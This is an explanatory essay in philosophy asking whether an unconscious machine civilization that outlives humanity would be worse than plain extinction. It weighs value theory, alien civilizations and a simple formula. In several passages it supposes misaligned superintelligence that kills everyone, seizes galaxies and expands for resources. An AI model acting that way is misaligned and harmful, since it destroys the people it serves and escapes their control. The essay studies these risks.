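# Would an unconscious successor civilization be worse than human extinction?

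## What is being compared, and the terms needed

An unconscious successor civilization is a hypothetical civilization of machines that descends from human work, outlasts humanity and feels nothing. The machines would pursue goals, build, calculate and perhaps spread through space, but none of it would go well or badly for anyone. Philosophers and AI researchers have described such futures since the early 2000s, usually as disasters. They have usually compared them with a future in which people or other conscious beings flourish, and almost any empty future looks terrible by that comparison. Humanity dies out in both of the futures compared here, and the question is whether it would be better, worse or neither if unfeeling machines carried on afterwards.

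A being is "conscious" if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. A dog with a toothache is conscious, while a pocket calculator is unconscious on almost any account. Something has "final value" if it is valuable for its own sake. Happiness is the usual candidate, whereas people want money only for what it buys. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can have final value if nobody experiences it.

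### The two outcomes

In plain extinction, every human dies and no machine that can repair itself or build another keeps running, though buildings may stand for a while. Earth's other life continues, and the rest of space stays as it was. With an unconscious successor, every human also dies, but a technological civilization that humans started continues to pursue goals and use resources.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the event in which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Humanity could go extinct because everyone freely stopped having children, or because machines killed everyone within a week. Comparing a peaceful extinction with a violent machine takeover would mostly mean comparing two ways of dying. The comparison here therefore assumes that both outcomes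 involve the same number of deaths, the same fear and pain, and the same lives cut short, so that any difference between them must lie in what follows.

"Human extinction" has several meanings, and Torres warns in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that they can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best. A Salon article (2023) names some of them. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out for good, final extinction means that it also leaves no successors, and normative extinction means that we have successors but they lack some attribute or capacity. This report compares final extinction with replacement by an unconscious successor civilization, which is terminal but not final extinction. Anyone who thinks our descendants ought to be conscious would also call that replacement normative extinction.

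After the deaths, the obvious physical difference between the two outcomes is what happens to the reachable resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or a rival prevents it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the outer limit at a few billion galaxies in *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). After plain extinction, nearly all of these resources go unused until other conscious beings reach them, if any ever do, whether a species that evolves later on Earth or a civilization from elsewhere. An unconscious successor would already be using some or all of them.

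### Why the successor need not be a zombie

The idea of an unconscious successor assumes much less than the idea of a philosophical "zombie", so doubts about zombies need not extend to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* defines zombies as creatures "exactly like us in all physical respects but without conscious experiences". If such creatures are possible, then physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts about minds, seems to be false. Physicalists typically answer that zombies are impossible.

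Physicalists can accept that an unconscious successor is possible, because it is not a physical copy of anyone and its hardware and internal organization can differ from a brain's to any degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists even accept that a being that resembled a human only in behavior or function might lack experience. Functionalists, who hold that mental states consist in causal relations among inputs, internal states and outputs, would deny this of a full functional duplicate, but they can still accept that a capable machine that works in some other way might be unconscious. Only behaviorism, the view that having a mind is nothing more than a disposition to behave in certain ways, would rule out an unconscious successor, and then only if the machines behaved enough like conscious beings.

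The comparison requires a successor that is capable and feels nothing. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of capability without feeling. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players. Stock markets predict short-term price movements better than people do. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner, fits on one line, and no step in it involves self-awareness. These examples are limited evidence, because running a civilization is very different from playing chess, and AIXI would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some subtler aspect of thought that AIXI leaves out might still require consciousness. Nobody knows whether it does, and the comparison assumes that the machines have no experience.

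### How such a civilization could arise

Competition could produce an unconscious civilization without anybody wanting it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines a world in which people can "upload", that is, run a detailed copy of a brain as software. Engineers then learn to isolate single faculties from uploaded minds and connect them to one another. An upload can rent a better arithmetic module instead of using its own, then a language module, and finally the module that makes its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things for themselves are less efficient and are gradually displaced by those that don't. Eventually the economy may have no place for human-like minds, and whatever replaces them may have no experiences.

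Bostrom does not predict this, and he grants that the most efficient bundle of modules might turn out to be roughly human-sized. His aim is to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good. He also distinguishes two ways conscious agents could lose. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on indefinitely as a shrinking fraction of the whole. Only the first leads to the outcome discussed here.

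A decade later, Bostrom (2014) no longer relied on uploads. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, he argues that even if machine intelligence began with conscious copies of human brains, competition could push later designs further and further from the brain. Joe Carlsmith has given a talk on a broader worry, that consciousness and other good things could lose out to "locust-like" value systems that maximize growth and power for their own sake. He says this could happen even after engineers solve the problem of making AI do what its makers intend.

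The best-known picture of the result is also Bostrom's. The 2004 essay describes a society richer and more intricate than ours that is, in a sense, "uninhabited", and *Superintelligence* calls it a Disneyland with no children. Bostrom objects that nobody would benefit from all this wealth. He gives the example of a corporation, which has value only so far as it serves somebody's needs. Replacing flesh with silicon would not be the catastrophe in his view, because conscious machines whose welfare mattered would count as inhabitants too.

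A single superintelligence could bring about the same emptiness without any competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that feelings help humans think but that other machinery could do the same job, just as a robot arm can lift things without blood. An AI that started out unconscious would then have no reason to become conscious. One that started out conscious might remove its feelings as it redesigned itself, unless it valued them. They picture the stars across ten thousand light years enclosed in shells that harvest their energy, with nobody happy about it. They call all this a guess, though they give a superintelligence "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" of caring about consciousness. No experiment supports that figure. The argument about efficiency is also incomplete, since showing that a mind can work without consciousness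 does not show that the most efficient way to build one leaves it out.

People might also build unconscious machines on purpose. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) proposes AI designs that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Since nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, he looks for systems to which hardly any theory could apply. His model case is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and has almost no inner workings that could count as conscious under any theory. Engineers could make existing networks more like a lookup table, build them so that they could never bind information into a unified experience, or remove the structures that popular theories require for consciousness. Hoel's reasons are humane, since such machines could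 not suffer and would have no grounds for treating their own survival as an end in itself.

Hoel argues that machines designed to be unconscious would be less likely to replace humanity, because neither they nor their human sympathizers could regard them as a worthy successor species. But he allows that problems of alignment and safety would remain. If these machines replaced us anyway, our successors would be unconscious by our design, though Hoel does not draw this conclusion. Under present conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares also favor making AI systems less likely to be conscious, to avoid mistreating them. A policy that protects machines from suffering today could therefore make any machine civilization that outlived us more likely to be unconscious.

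### A formula for the comparison

The rival views are easier to keep apart with a little notation. The formula below does not come from the literature; it is an aid to the reader. Let 1 stand for the value that a good human-descended civilization would have made of its reachable resources. The other quantities are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| f | Share used by others: the fraction of humanity's reachable resources that other conscious beings would use after plain extinction | 0 to 1 |
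| q | Relative value: how much good those others would make of a unit of resources, where a good human-descended civilization scores 1 | Negative, zero or positive, possibly above 1 |
| b | Blocked share: the fraction of that use by others which the successor would prevent | 0 to 1 |
| s | Final value of the successor itself | Zero if value requires experience |
| k | Gain to later minds from what the successor preserves | Zero or positive |
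| m | Value of any conscious minds the successor makes | Negative, zero or positive |

Plain extinction leaves behind whatever other beings make of the resources:

f × q

The successor leaves the part of this that it does not block, plus whatever it contributes:

(1 − b) × f × q + s + k + m

Subtract the first expression from the second, and the unblocked part cancels. The difference, successor minus extinction, is:

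**s + k + m − b × f × q**

A positive result means that the successor is the better of the two outcomes, a negative result that it is the worse. The views then come down to a line each:

- **Equal:** s, k and m are all zero, and so is at least one of b, f and q, because the successor adds nothing and shuts out nothing of value.
- **Successor worse:** b × f × q is positive and larger than s + k + m, because the machines take resources that others would have used well.
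- **Successor better:** s + k + m is larger than b × f × q, because the machines have value themselves, preserve something useful or make good lives.

The sign of q can determine whether an empty successor is better or worse than extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that others would use 40 percent of the resources (f = 0.4), that they would do half as well with them as we would have (q = 0.5), and that the successor would block 90 percent of this (b = 0.9). Plain extinction then leaves a value of 0.20. A successor that contributes nothing itself leaves 0.02, so it is worse by 0.18. If those other beings would instead lead lives that are bad on balance, with q = −0.5, blocking them prevents harm. Extinction then leaves −0.20 and the same successor leaves −0.02, so the successor is better by 0.18.

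Other civilizations count toward f only if they would use resources that humanity could have reached, so happy aliens far outside our range add nothing. Earth's animals do count, but they use a tiny part of those resources. The gain k includes only what later minds get from the successor's records or works that they would not have had otherwise. The term m can differ from zero even though the civilization itself feels nothing. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that an AI might model human beings in such detail that the models were briefly conscious.

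Small decimals can also be misleading because the unit is so large. If the reachable resources amount to a few billion galaxies, a difference of 0.001 equals the value a good civilization would get from a few million of them.

The formula assumes that value adds up across beings and grows in proportion to the resources they use, and some moral views reject both assumptions. When the inputs are uncertain, one has to calculate f × q within each scenario and then average the results, because multiplying the averages of f and q can give a wrong answer. For example, two scenarios might be equally likely. In one, others use all the resources and their lives are neutral (f = 1, q = 0). In the other, nobody else exists, but the members of any civilization that did exist would have had splendid lives (f = 0, q = 1). The averages of f and q are both 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25, but the correct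 answer is zero because the successor shuts out nothing of value in either scenario.

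## The case that the two outcomes are equally bad

The simplest answer is that once everyone is dead, it makes no difference whether unfeeling machines carry on. Nobody enjoys an empty galaxy, and nobody enjoys a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing. Both outcomes are terrible next to a future in which people flourish, and on this view they fall short of it by the same amount. The argument has three premises:

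1. Nothing has final value unless someone experiences it.
2. After plain extinction, no other conscious beings would use the resources that the successor would have taken.
3. The successor neither helps later conscious minds nor creates any.

In the formula, the first premise sets s to zero, the second sets f to zero, and the third sets k and m to zero. Every term is then zero, so the difference between the outcomes is zero.

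The argument for equality depends on all three premises. If one fails, its term generally stays in the formula, and the outcomes are equally bad only if a gain exactly cancels a loss. The second premise is slightly stronger than necessary, because it requires f to be zero when a zero for q or b would also be enough.

The argument needs more than its first premise, which shows at most that an unconscious civilization is as valueless in itself as empty space. The civilization could still have worse effects by preventing conscious beings from later living in that space, just as filling an empty apartment with concrete would prevent a family from moving in.

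### Two ways of classifying the outcomes

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classifies both outcomes as existential catastrophes, but of different kinds. One kind is human extinction, and another is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. His examples of the latter include unconscious machines replacing biological intelligence. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so on his definitions a takeover by such machines need not count as human extinction.

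Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Extinction and an unconscious successor would both be existential catastrophes, so somebody who followed only this rule would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The rule makes sense for people who can still hope to avoid both, but one existential catastrophe can be worse than another, and Bostrom does not present the rule as a complete ranking of futures.

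*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) uses a finer scale. Nate Soares sorts possible futures into seven bins and gives odds for each bin under several scenarios. The bins describe what happens to our "universe-shard", the region that holds the reachable resources. In one scenario, humans build a misaligned AI, meaning a superintelligent AI whose goals differ from what we would ideally want.

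| Bin | Meaning | Soares's chance if AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 percent of the future's potential value | Under 0.5% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a region full of glorious human civilizations | Under 0.5% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a region full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Under 0.5% |
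| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | About 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | About 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but well short of the worst possible | Under 0.5% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

Soares gives 9 to 1 odds for Unconscious Meh over Conscious Meh. He calls his numbers very rough, unstable and off the cuff, so they are one researcher's opinion rather than a measurement.

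The Unconscious Meh bin covers everything from an empty region up to the threshold for Pretty Good, so a future in it can be better than nothing. It cannot be worse than an empty region, because the bin's definition excludes such futures, which would have to go into one of the dystopia bins. The scale therefore does not support the view that an unconscious successor is as bad as extinction and no worse, although it may seem to, especially since Soares expects misaligned AI to leave a "valueless wasteland".

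The bins cover only the region humanity could reach, and the benchmark is that region with nothing in it. But the region might not stay empty after plain extinction, because aliens whose borders would have stopped us could expand into it. If they would have built something wonderful there and the machines got there first, the region might be no worse than empty but still much worse than it would have been after plain extinction. Soares himself thinks that expanding aliens probably exist and that a random species of them would, on average, do much better than nothing. His scale can therefore support the claim that the two outcomes are equally bad only if we also assume that no aliens would settle the region after plain extinction.

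### Whether anyone else would use the resources

Much of the theory about humanity's future leaves out other civilizations, so it is easy to assume without noticing that no others will come along. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord (2023) represents the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of our future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing our future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Ord does not use this framework to compare extinction with an unconscious successor, but it would make the two outcomes equally bad if the machines have no value. In both cases the curve drops to zero when everyone dies and stays there, so the area between the two curves is zero.

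The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a comment on Ord's chapter that "humanity" leaves out alien civilizations and any technological species that might evolve on Earth after us. He thought one could reasonably see a 90 percent chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth if *Homo sapiens* died out, and a 90 percent chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would have settled, though he did not claim these figures as his own estimates. He thought one could also reasonably consider the aliens' civilizations about as valuable as ours. Somebody who accepted all this would have to reject the second premise, because the resources would very probably be used.

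Ord's reply appears in the notes to Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces a series of posts on how alien civilizations should affect long-term priorities. Ord gave two reasons for leaving aliens out. He thinks it "more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe", the part of the universe that our actions could influence. He also said that civilizations could interact in many ways and that it is unclear which model is best. But he called the presence of aliens "quite a plausible possibility" and said that some of the dynamics were worth analyzing.

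If Ord is right, the second premise is close to true in the most likely world, but the argument for equality requires more than that. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that we are alone. In the other 30 percent of cases, the successor might still take a great deal from others, and the expected loss is 30 percent of what it takes on average in those cases. Someone who is fairly confident that we are alone should think the two outcomes are probably about equal, but that doesn't mean she should be indifferent between them, just as someone who thinks a building is probably empty should not be indifferent about demolishing it.

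The second premise is also not strictly true even if there are no aliens. Earth's animals would survive if only humans went extinct, and many of them are probably conscious. Machines that covered the planet with factories would kill them and prevent their descendants from being born. This loss is negligible if outcomes are measured in galaxies, but not if the next hundred million years of animal life on Earth matter in their own right.

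### Whether the machines would create minds

The third premise partly follows from the second. If no later minds would exist without the machines, only minds the machines create could inherit their libraries. The second premise leaves open whether an unconscious civilization might run conscious computations.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect consciousness to be absent or at least rare in such a future. They allow that the most efficient form of some very deep kind of reflection might be conscious. But an AI that wanted as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would probably not need to spend most of its matter and energy on such reflection.

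That is a reasonable argument that conscious processes would be rare, but the premise is that there would be none. If the machines devoted one millionth of the resources of a few billion galaxies to conscious processes, that would still be a few thousand galaxies' worth. The resulting minds might enjoy their existence or suffer through it, and the argument about efficiency doesn't settle which. MacAskill pointed out in the same comment that a misaligned AI that promoted suffering, or something that involved a lot of suffering, would be much worse than one that promoted something valueless. So m could be small compared with what a good civilization would have achieved and still be enormous by ordinary standards, in which case it would matter whether m was positive or negative.

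### Whether anything can be good if nobody experiences it

The first premise is the philosophical core of the argument, and it predates worries about machines. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it would not be rational to aim at producing beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it. He thought that knowledge and other ideals, too, are worth seeking only for what they contribute to the lives of conscious beings. He also thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. If he was right about value, then s is exactly zero, however beautiful the machines' cities are and however much physics they work out. The two outcomes would be equally bad, and both would be calamities because of the happiness they lack.

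G. E. Moore disagreed with Sidgwick in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other as ugly as they could conceive. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If Moore was right, something can be good without anyone experiencing it, so s does not have to be zero.

One objection to the thought experiment is that readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing the beautiful one is pleasant. It is hard to know whether they prefer that world or just enjoy picturing it. Later in the same book, Moore himself agreed with Sidgwick so far as to call the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In his *Ethics* (1912), he seems to have denied that unseen beauty has any value in itself, holding that anything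 good in itself must include some consciousness.

However, even a negligible value might break the tie. Moore was comparing unseen beauty with the enjoyment of beauty, next to which it hardly counts. But neither an unconscious successor nor extinction in an otherwise lifeless universe involves any enjoyment, so there is no other value to outweigh a very small one.

Moore's example also gives no reason to think that the successor would be better than extinction. Extinction without a successor would leave the stars and Earth's forests intact, while the machines might enclose the stars and take the planets apart for materials. In his comments on Ord's chapter, MacAskill lists Earth's ecosystem and natural landmarks such as Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, among the things that might have intrinsic value. If they do, a successor that quarries them would destroy value that extinction would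 have preserved. The term s should therefore be net of the value the machines destroy, and it could easily be negative. Moore's two worlds give us reason to doubt that the outcomes are exactly equal, but they don't show which is better.

Soares offers a more direct reason to think that s might be positive. He sorts possible aliens into four types, according to whether they are conscious and whether they turn galaxies into something worthwhile. He guesses that the most common type is "unconscious brethren", creatures that feel nothing yet fill their galaxies with something we would rightly celebrate. He finds it plausible that on reflection humanity would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures doing what evolved creatures do to an empty one, even if none of them were conscious. He also doubts that "experience", as we now understand the word, is what separates beings that matter morally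 from things that don't.

Some of Soares's examples include conscious humans. In one, humans trade with crystal formations that have no feelings but a wildly strange culture and an amazing history, and he says the crystals might make fascinating conversation partners. Sidgwick could accept all of that, because the humans would be the ones fascinated, and without them there would be no fascination. Only Soares's claim about a universe in which no creature is conscious contradicts the first premise. He supports it mainly with his sense that such a universe would be cool, a reaction he calls fallible. That reaction is open to the same worry as Moore's beautiful world, since the reader is again imagining the universe as a conscious observer would see it.

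Even if Soares is right about unconscious aliens, it would take a further argument to extend his view to the machines that replace us. The aliens he describes are evolved creatures with many goals and a long history of their own. He expects misaligned AI to produce something closer to a galaxy of tiny identical molecular shapes, and he does not suggest that we would prefer that to nothing. A positive s is more plausible for a successor with something like a culture than for one that makes the same object forever. "Unconscious successor" covers both, so a single value of s may not fit every case.

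### Equality for people who care about humanity in particular

Another argument that the two outcomes are equally bad does not assume an otherwise empty universe. Some people care about humanity in particular, including its people, languages and unfinished projects. Extinction and replacement by an unconscious successor would both end the people, and perhaps the languages and projects too. For those who care about these losses, it doesn't matter whether aliens would otherwise have used the resources.

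Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, observes that many people intuitively favor outcomes that benefit *Homo sapiens* even at the expense of other animals and aliens. He calls this a bias and notes that it would keep humanity's long future important even if the universe held plenty of other valuable life. A person who gave no weight to non-human lives would set every term in the formula except s to zero. She would also set s to zero if she saw nothing of humanity in the machines.

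In the simplest version of this approach, only the people who die matter. Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that we have no duty to bring happy people into existence, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to remain childless. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion about wrongness in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She asks which principles people could reasonably reject, and finds no grounds for rejecting one that permits extinction if it has no unwanted effects on people alive at the time. On views like these, extinction is bad or wrong only because of its effects on existing people. The comparison here assumes the same deaths in both outcomes, so on these views the two are equally bad.

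Narveson and Finneron-Burns set aside merely possible people, who would never exist and so have no complaint. But aliens who already exist, or who will exist whatever happens on Earth, would have as good a complaint as anyone if machines from Earth took their sun. A view that ignores merely possible people can therefore still count the successor as worse than extinction, provided that it allows aliens to have complaints.

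Other writers think extinction is bad partly because of what would be missing afterwards. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Much of what people value is human activity, and his examples include singing, dancing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes. All of it would disappear with the human race, and an unconscious successor would not bring it back. Machines could produce the sounds of a song or the words of a joke, but Scheffler was not hoping to preserve friendships in which neither friend feels anything. On his account, the two outcomes are almost equally bad.

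The two outcomes may differ in value if what we value doesn't need anyone to take part in it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that extinction would be a pity because it would leave humanity's business unfinished, and others have given a complete scientific theory of the universe as an example of such business. Unconscious machines might complete the theory, but that wouldn't finish our business if we wanted to understand the theory and not just for it to exist. Most scientists would presumably say they wanted to understand it. Works of art are harder to reconcile with the view that the outcomes are equally bad. After plain extinction, the paintings in museums would rot. Machines might keep the museum roofs repaired for a billion years, and a person who wants the paintings to survive for their own sake would have some reason to prefer that.

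Günther Anders, a German philosopher of the nuclear age, wrote that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because with nobody left to remember them it would be as if they had never existed. An unconscious machine civilization might keep complete records of their lives. But if remembering requires someone to whom the past means something, records that no conscious being ever consults would not prevent this second death, and the two outcomes would be equally bad in this respect. They would still differ for someone who only wanted some trace of the dead to remain, since the machines would preserve one and plain extinction, in the long run, probably would not.

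The largest difficulty for most people drawn to the human-centred view is that it makes the two outcomes equally bad only if they care about humans exclusively. Caring more about humans than about aliens is common and may be reasonable, but it only reduces how much the aliens' loss counts. Suppose someone counts an alien's happiness at a thousandth of a human's and thinks that value adds up. If the machines would deprive happy aliens of a billion galaxies, she should regard that as equivalent to depriving humans of a million galaxies. To be indifferent between the two outcomes, she would have to give no weight to the aliens or the whales.

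## The case that an unconscious civilization is worse because it shuts other minds out

Anyone who gives aliens some moral weight has a reason to prefer human extinction to an unconscious successor. If humanity dies out and leaves no successor, the galaxies within our reach stay open to whoever comes later. An unconscious successor that spread through those galaxies would keep everyone else out, and if value requires experience, it would create nothing of value there.

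### How the machines would shut others out

An unconscious civilization would probably have reason to expand, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro helped popularize this argument. An AI that makes titanium cubes can make more of them with two stars than with one. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as keeping a single object intact for as long as possible, could use distant galaxies as fuel later, and controlling them would keep rivals away. The argument does not cover every goal. An AI that cared only about the next week would have no use for a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach, and neither would one whose goals included staying where it is.

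Expansion shuts others out only if the machines keep what they reach. They probably could, if defence is easier than attack in space. The defender of a galaxy may have had millions of years to prepare, while an attacker has to bring everything across the gap between galaxies. A defender that could destroy anything useful before losing it would also leave the attacker with nothing to win. But nobody knows whether defenders would have this advantage, and it is hard to predict what would happen if they didn't.

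Some planets in the machines' territory might already have life. The machines could take such a planet apart for materials, killing whatever lived there, or use up its star before intelligence had time to evolve. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) describes this effect on a cosmic scale. "Loud" aliens are civilizations that fill the universe early and so set a deadline by which any other advanced life has to appear. The paper uses this deadline to explain why humanity seems to have arisen so early in the history of the universe. The deadline would be the same if nobody in the loud civilization were conscious.

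The machines might be unable to destroy an older civilization that already travelled between galaxies, but that civilization would find the space beyond its border taken. Suppose there is one technological civilization for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its own hundred and those of the civilizations next to it. If a plague kills everyone on Earth, our neighbours can eventually divide our hundred galaxies among themselves. If machines from Earth hold those galaxies, the neighbours get none of them and may also lose some of their own that they hadn't reached yet.

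A flourishing human civilization would also shut out some other minds. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* warns that humanity, if it came first, might wipe out all later alien civilizations or prevent them from arising, and classes this as a distinct kind of global catastrophe. But conscious descendants, unlike an unconscious successor, would at least benefit from the galaxies they took.

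### How much worse

EA Forum's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, an index of posts on a discussion site about effective altruism, lists a September 2019 post on how alien colonization would affect the ranking of existential risks. The post argues that a rogue AI would probably keep Earth and the surrounding regions for itself, whereas aliens could still move in after a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster. It concludes that if the aliens' values were at all like ours, the AI would be the worse catastrophe, and people should put more effort into preventing it.

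A commenter then turned the argument into a ratio. Suppose that if humanity were gone, aliens would eventually use 70 percent of the space we would have claimed, a figure from a simulation of how civilizations spread, and that they would use it as well as we would. Extinction would then lose 30 percent of the value of a good human future. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would take all of the space and produce nothing of value, so that all of that value would be lost. Preventing the AI catastrophe would therefore be about three times as good as preventing extinction.

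The same calculation works for other numbers. Plain extinction leaves f × q, so it loses 1 − f × q compared with a good human-descended civilization. A successor that contributes nothing leaves only the part of f × q that it doesn't block, so it loses 1 − (1 − b) × f × q. Dividing the second loss by the first gives:

**[1 − (1 − b) × f × q] / (1 − f × q)**

If the successor blocks everything, b is 1 and the ratio becomes 1 / (1 − f × q).

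| Share used by others (f) | Relative value (q) | Blocked share (b) | Loss from extinction | Loss from successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.2 |

The ratio is easy to misread when f × q is close to 1. It is 10 when f × q is 0.9 and 100 when f × q is 0.99, but the loss from the successor is 1 in both cases. The ratio grows only because the loss from extinction shrinks. The difference between the two losses, b × f × q, measures how much worse the successor is than extinction, and it cannot exceed 1 as long as the aliens do no better than we would have.

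Uncertainty about how much others would use causes a similar problem. The right method is to average the losses before taking their ratio. Suppose there is an even chance that others would use none of the resources or 90 percent of them, with q and b both equal to 1. The loss from extinction is 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55, and the loss from the successor is 1 either way, so the ratio is about 1.8. Averaging the ratios from the two cases, 1 and 10, would wrongly give 5.5.

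These figures all assume that the machines' civilization has no value. Someone who suspects that unconscious culture or science is worth something can subtract that value from the loss. If the unconscious civilization is worth 20 percent as much as a good conscious one, the 3.3 in the first row of the table falls to about 2.7. For the ratio to fall to 1, it would have to be worth 70 percent as much. That is a lot to claim, even for someone who agrees with Soares that a universe of unconscious creatures could be worth having.

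Like the formula, the ratio is based on the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers views on which the total value of the world has an upper limit. If the universe already holds an enormous population elsewhere, any difference we make is comparatively small, and the paper points out that even on these views small differences count roughly in proportion to their size. Both losses would then shrink by about the same factor, so the ratio would hardly change. But if our region were all there was, a fairly small alien civilization might be enough to bring the total close to the limit. Extinction would then reduce the total very little, while a successor that shut out those aliens would eliminate nearly all of it, even if they would have used only 5 percent of the resources.

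*Beyond Existential Risk* also measures the value of human-originating life by the difference it makes to the value of the universe. On that scale, extinction scores zero, and an unconscious successor that keeps happy aliens out scores below zero.

### Whether the blocking would happen

The case is weaker if AI catastrophes often end without any expansion into space. In the standard picture, a single superintelligence kills everyone and then expands. People could also lose control gradually to many systems with narrow goals, and it's hard to tell what those systems would do about space. AI might also become able to kill everyone before it could survive on its own, because designing a pathogen is mostly intellectual work, while keeping power stations and chip factories running takes a lot of manual labour, which machines may take over later. A system that killed the people who maintained it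 would soon stop working, leaving no successor civilization.

This makes the average AI catastrophe less bad, though an expanding successor would be just as bad as before. If half of AI catastrophes led to an expanding successor and half to plain extinction, then with f = 0.7 and q = 1 the expected loss would be 0.65. The ratio would fall to 2.2, the same as if a successor were certain to block half of what others would have used. Caution about predicting a technology that nobody has built yet therefore lowers the ratio, but only near-certainty that the machines wouldn't expand would bring it close to 1.

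Other catastrophes might not leave space open either. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) lists uncontrolled human-made AI among the things that might colonize space after we are gone, along with aliens and a civilization of non-human animals. So a pandemic that killed everyone in a world full of capable robots could leave an unconscious successor even if no AI had turned against us. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues more generally that the value of preventing extinction depends on how we go extinct. The effect on other civilizations depends on whether something from Earth expands afterwards, and the cause of our extinction is only a rough guide to that.

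Strong neighbours are another reason b may be below 1. A powerful alien civilization could hold its borders or even push the machines back. It might also trade with them. Machines without feelings could still keep an agreement that served their goals, so the two sides might divide the territory without a fight. If the aliens ended up with half of what they would otherwise have used, the ratio would again be 2.2.

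But contact between powerful civilizations could also lead to war, and b leaves out most of the damage a war would do. It covers only the resources the aliens fail to use, not the suffering of soldiers and civilians or the loss of worlds that the aliens had settled long before and humanity could never have claimed. Strong neighbours might therefore lose less territory than weak ones and still be much worse off than if the machines had never arrived.

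### Whether the aliens' values would be close enough to ours

Aliens might fill our galaxies with things we wouldn't value. The 2019 post gives one reason to expect some overlap between their values and ours. Humans value fun and learning because these helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and they might have helped aliens too. The post rightly calls this weak evidence, since evolution also gave us cruelty, and a civilization that has redesigned itself may keep little of what it evolved with.

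Brauner and Grosse-Holz, quoted in the notes to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, draw a more cautious conclusion. They argue that what we would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain, so a civilization descended from us would likely share more of our considered preferences than an alien one. They conclude that we should prefer that our descendants get the space.

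That is a reason to set q below 1, but the successor is worse than extinction as long as q is above zero and the machines contribute nothing. Suppose the aliens would do only a tenth as well as we would, and would use 70 percent of the resources. The ratio of the two losses is then only about 1.08, but the difference between them is 7 percent of everything a good civilization could have done with its reachable resources. If the aliens' lives would be bad on balance, q is negative, and shutting them out counts in the successor's favour.

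Another commenter in the 2019 discussion offered a reason to protect the aliens' space even if we don't much like their plans for it. The idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and EA Forum lists several explainers of it from 2023 and 2024. Roughly, the universe may be so large that it contains many civilizations whose members reason much as we do. Some of them will also have to decide how hard to work at preventing an AI that would take space from others. If we decide to work hard at it for the sake of aliens whose values differ from ours, our choice has no effect on those distant civilizations, but it is evidence that similar reasoners there will do the same. Some of the civilizations they protect will have values like ours.

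The argument works only if the universe is very large and our decisions are correlated with those of distant strangers. It also requires a decision theory that gives weight to these correlations, such as evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. It won't persuade someone who cares only about what her choice causes.

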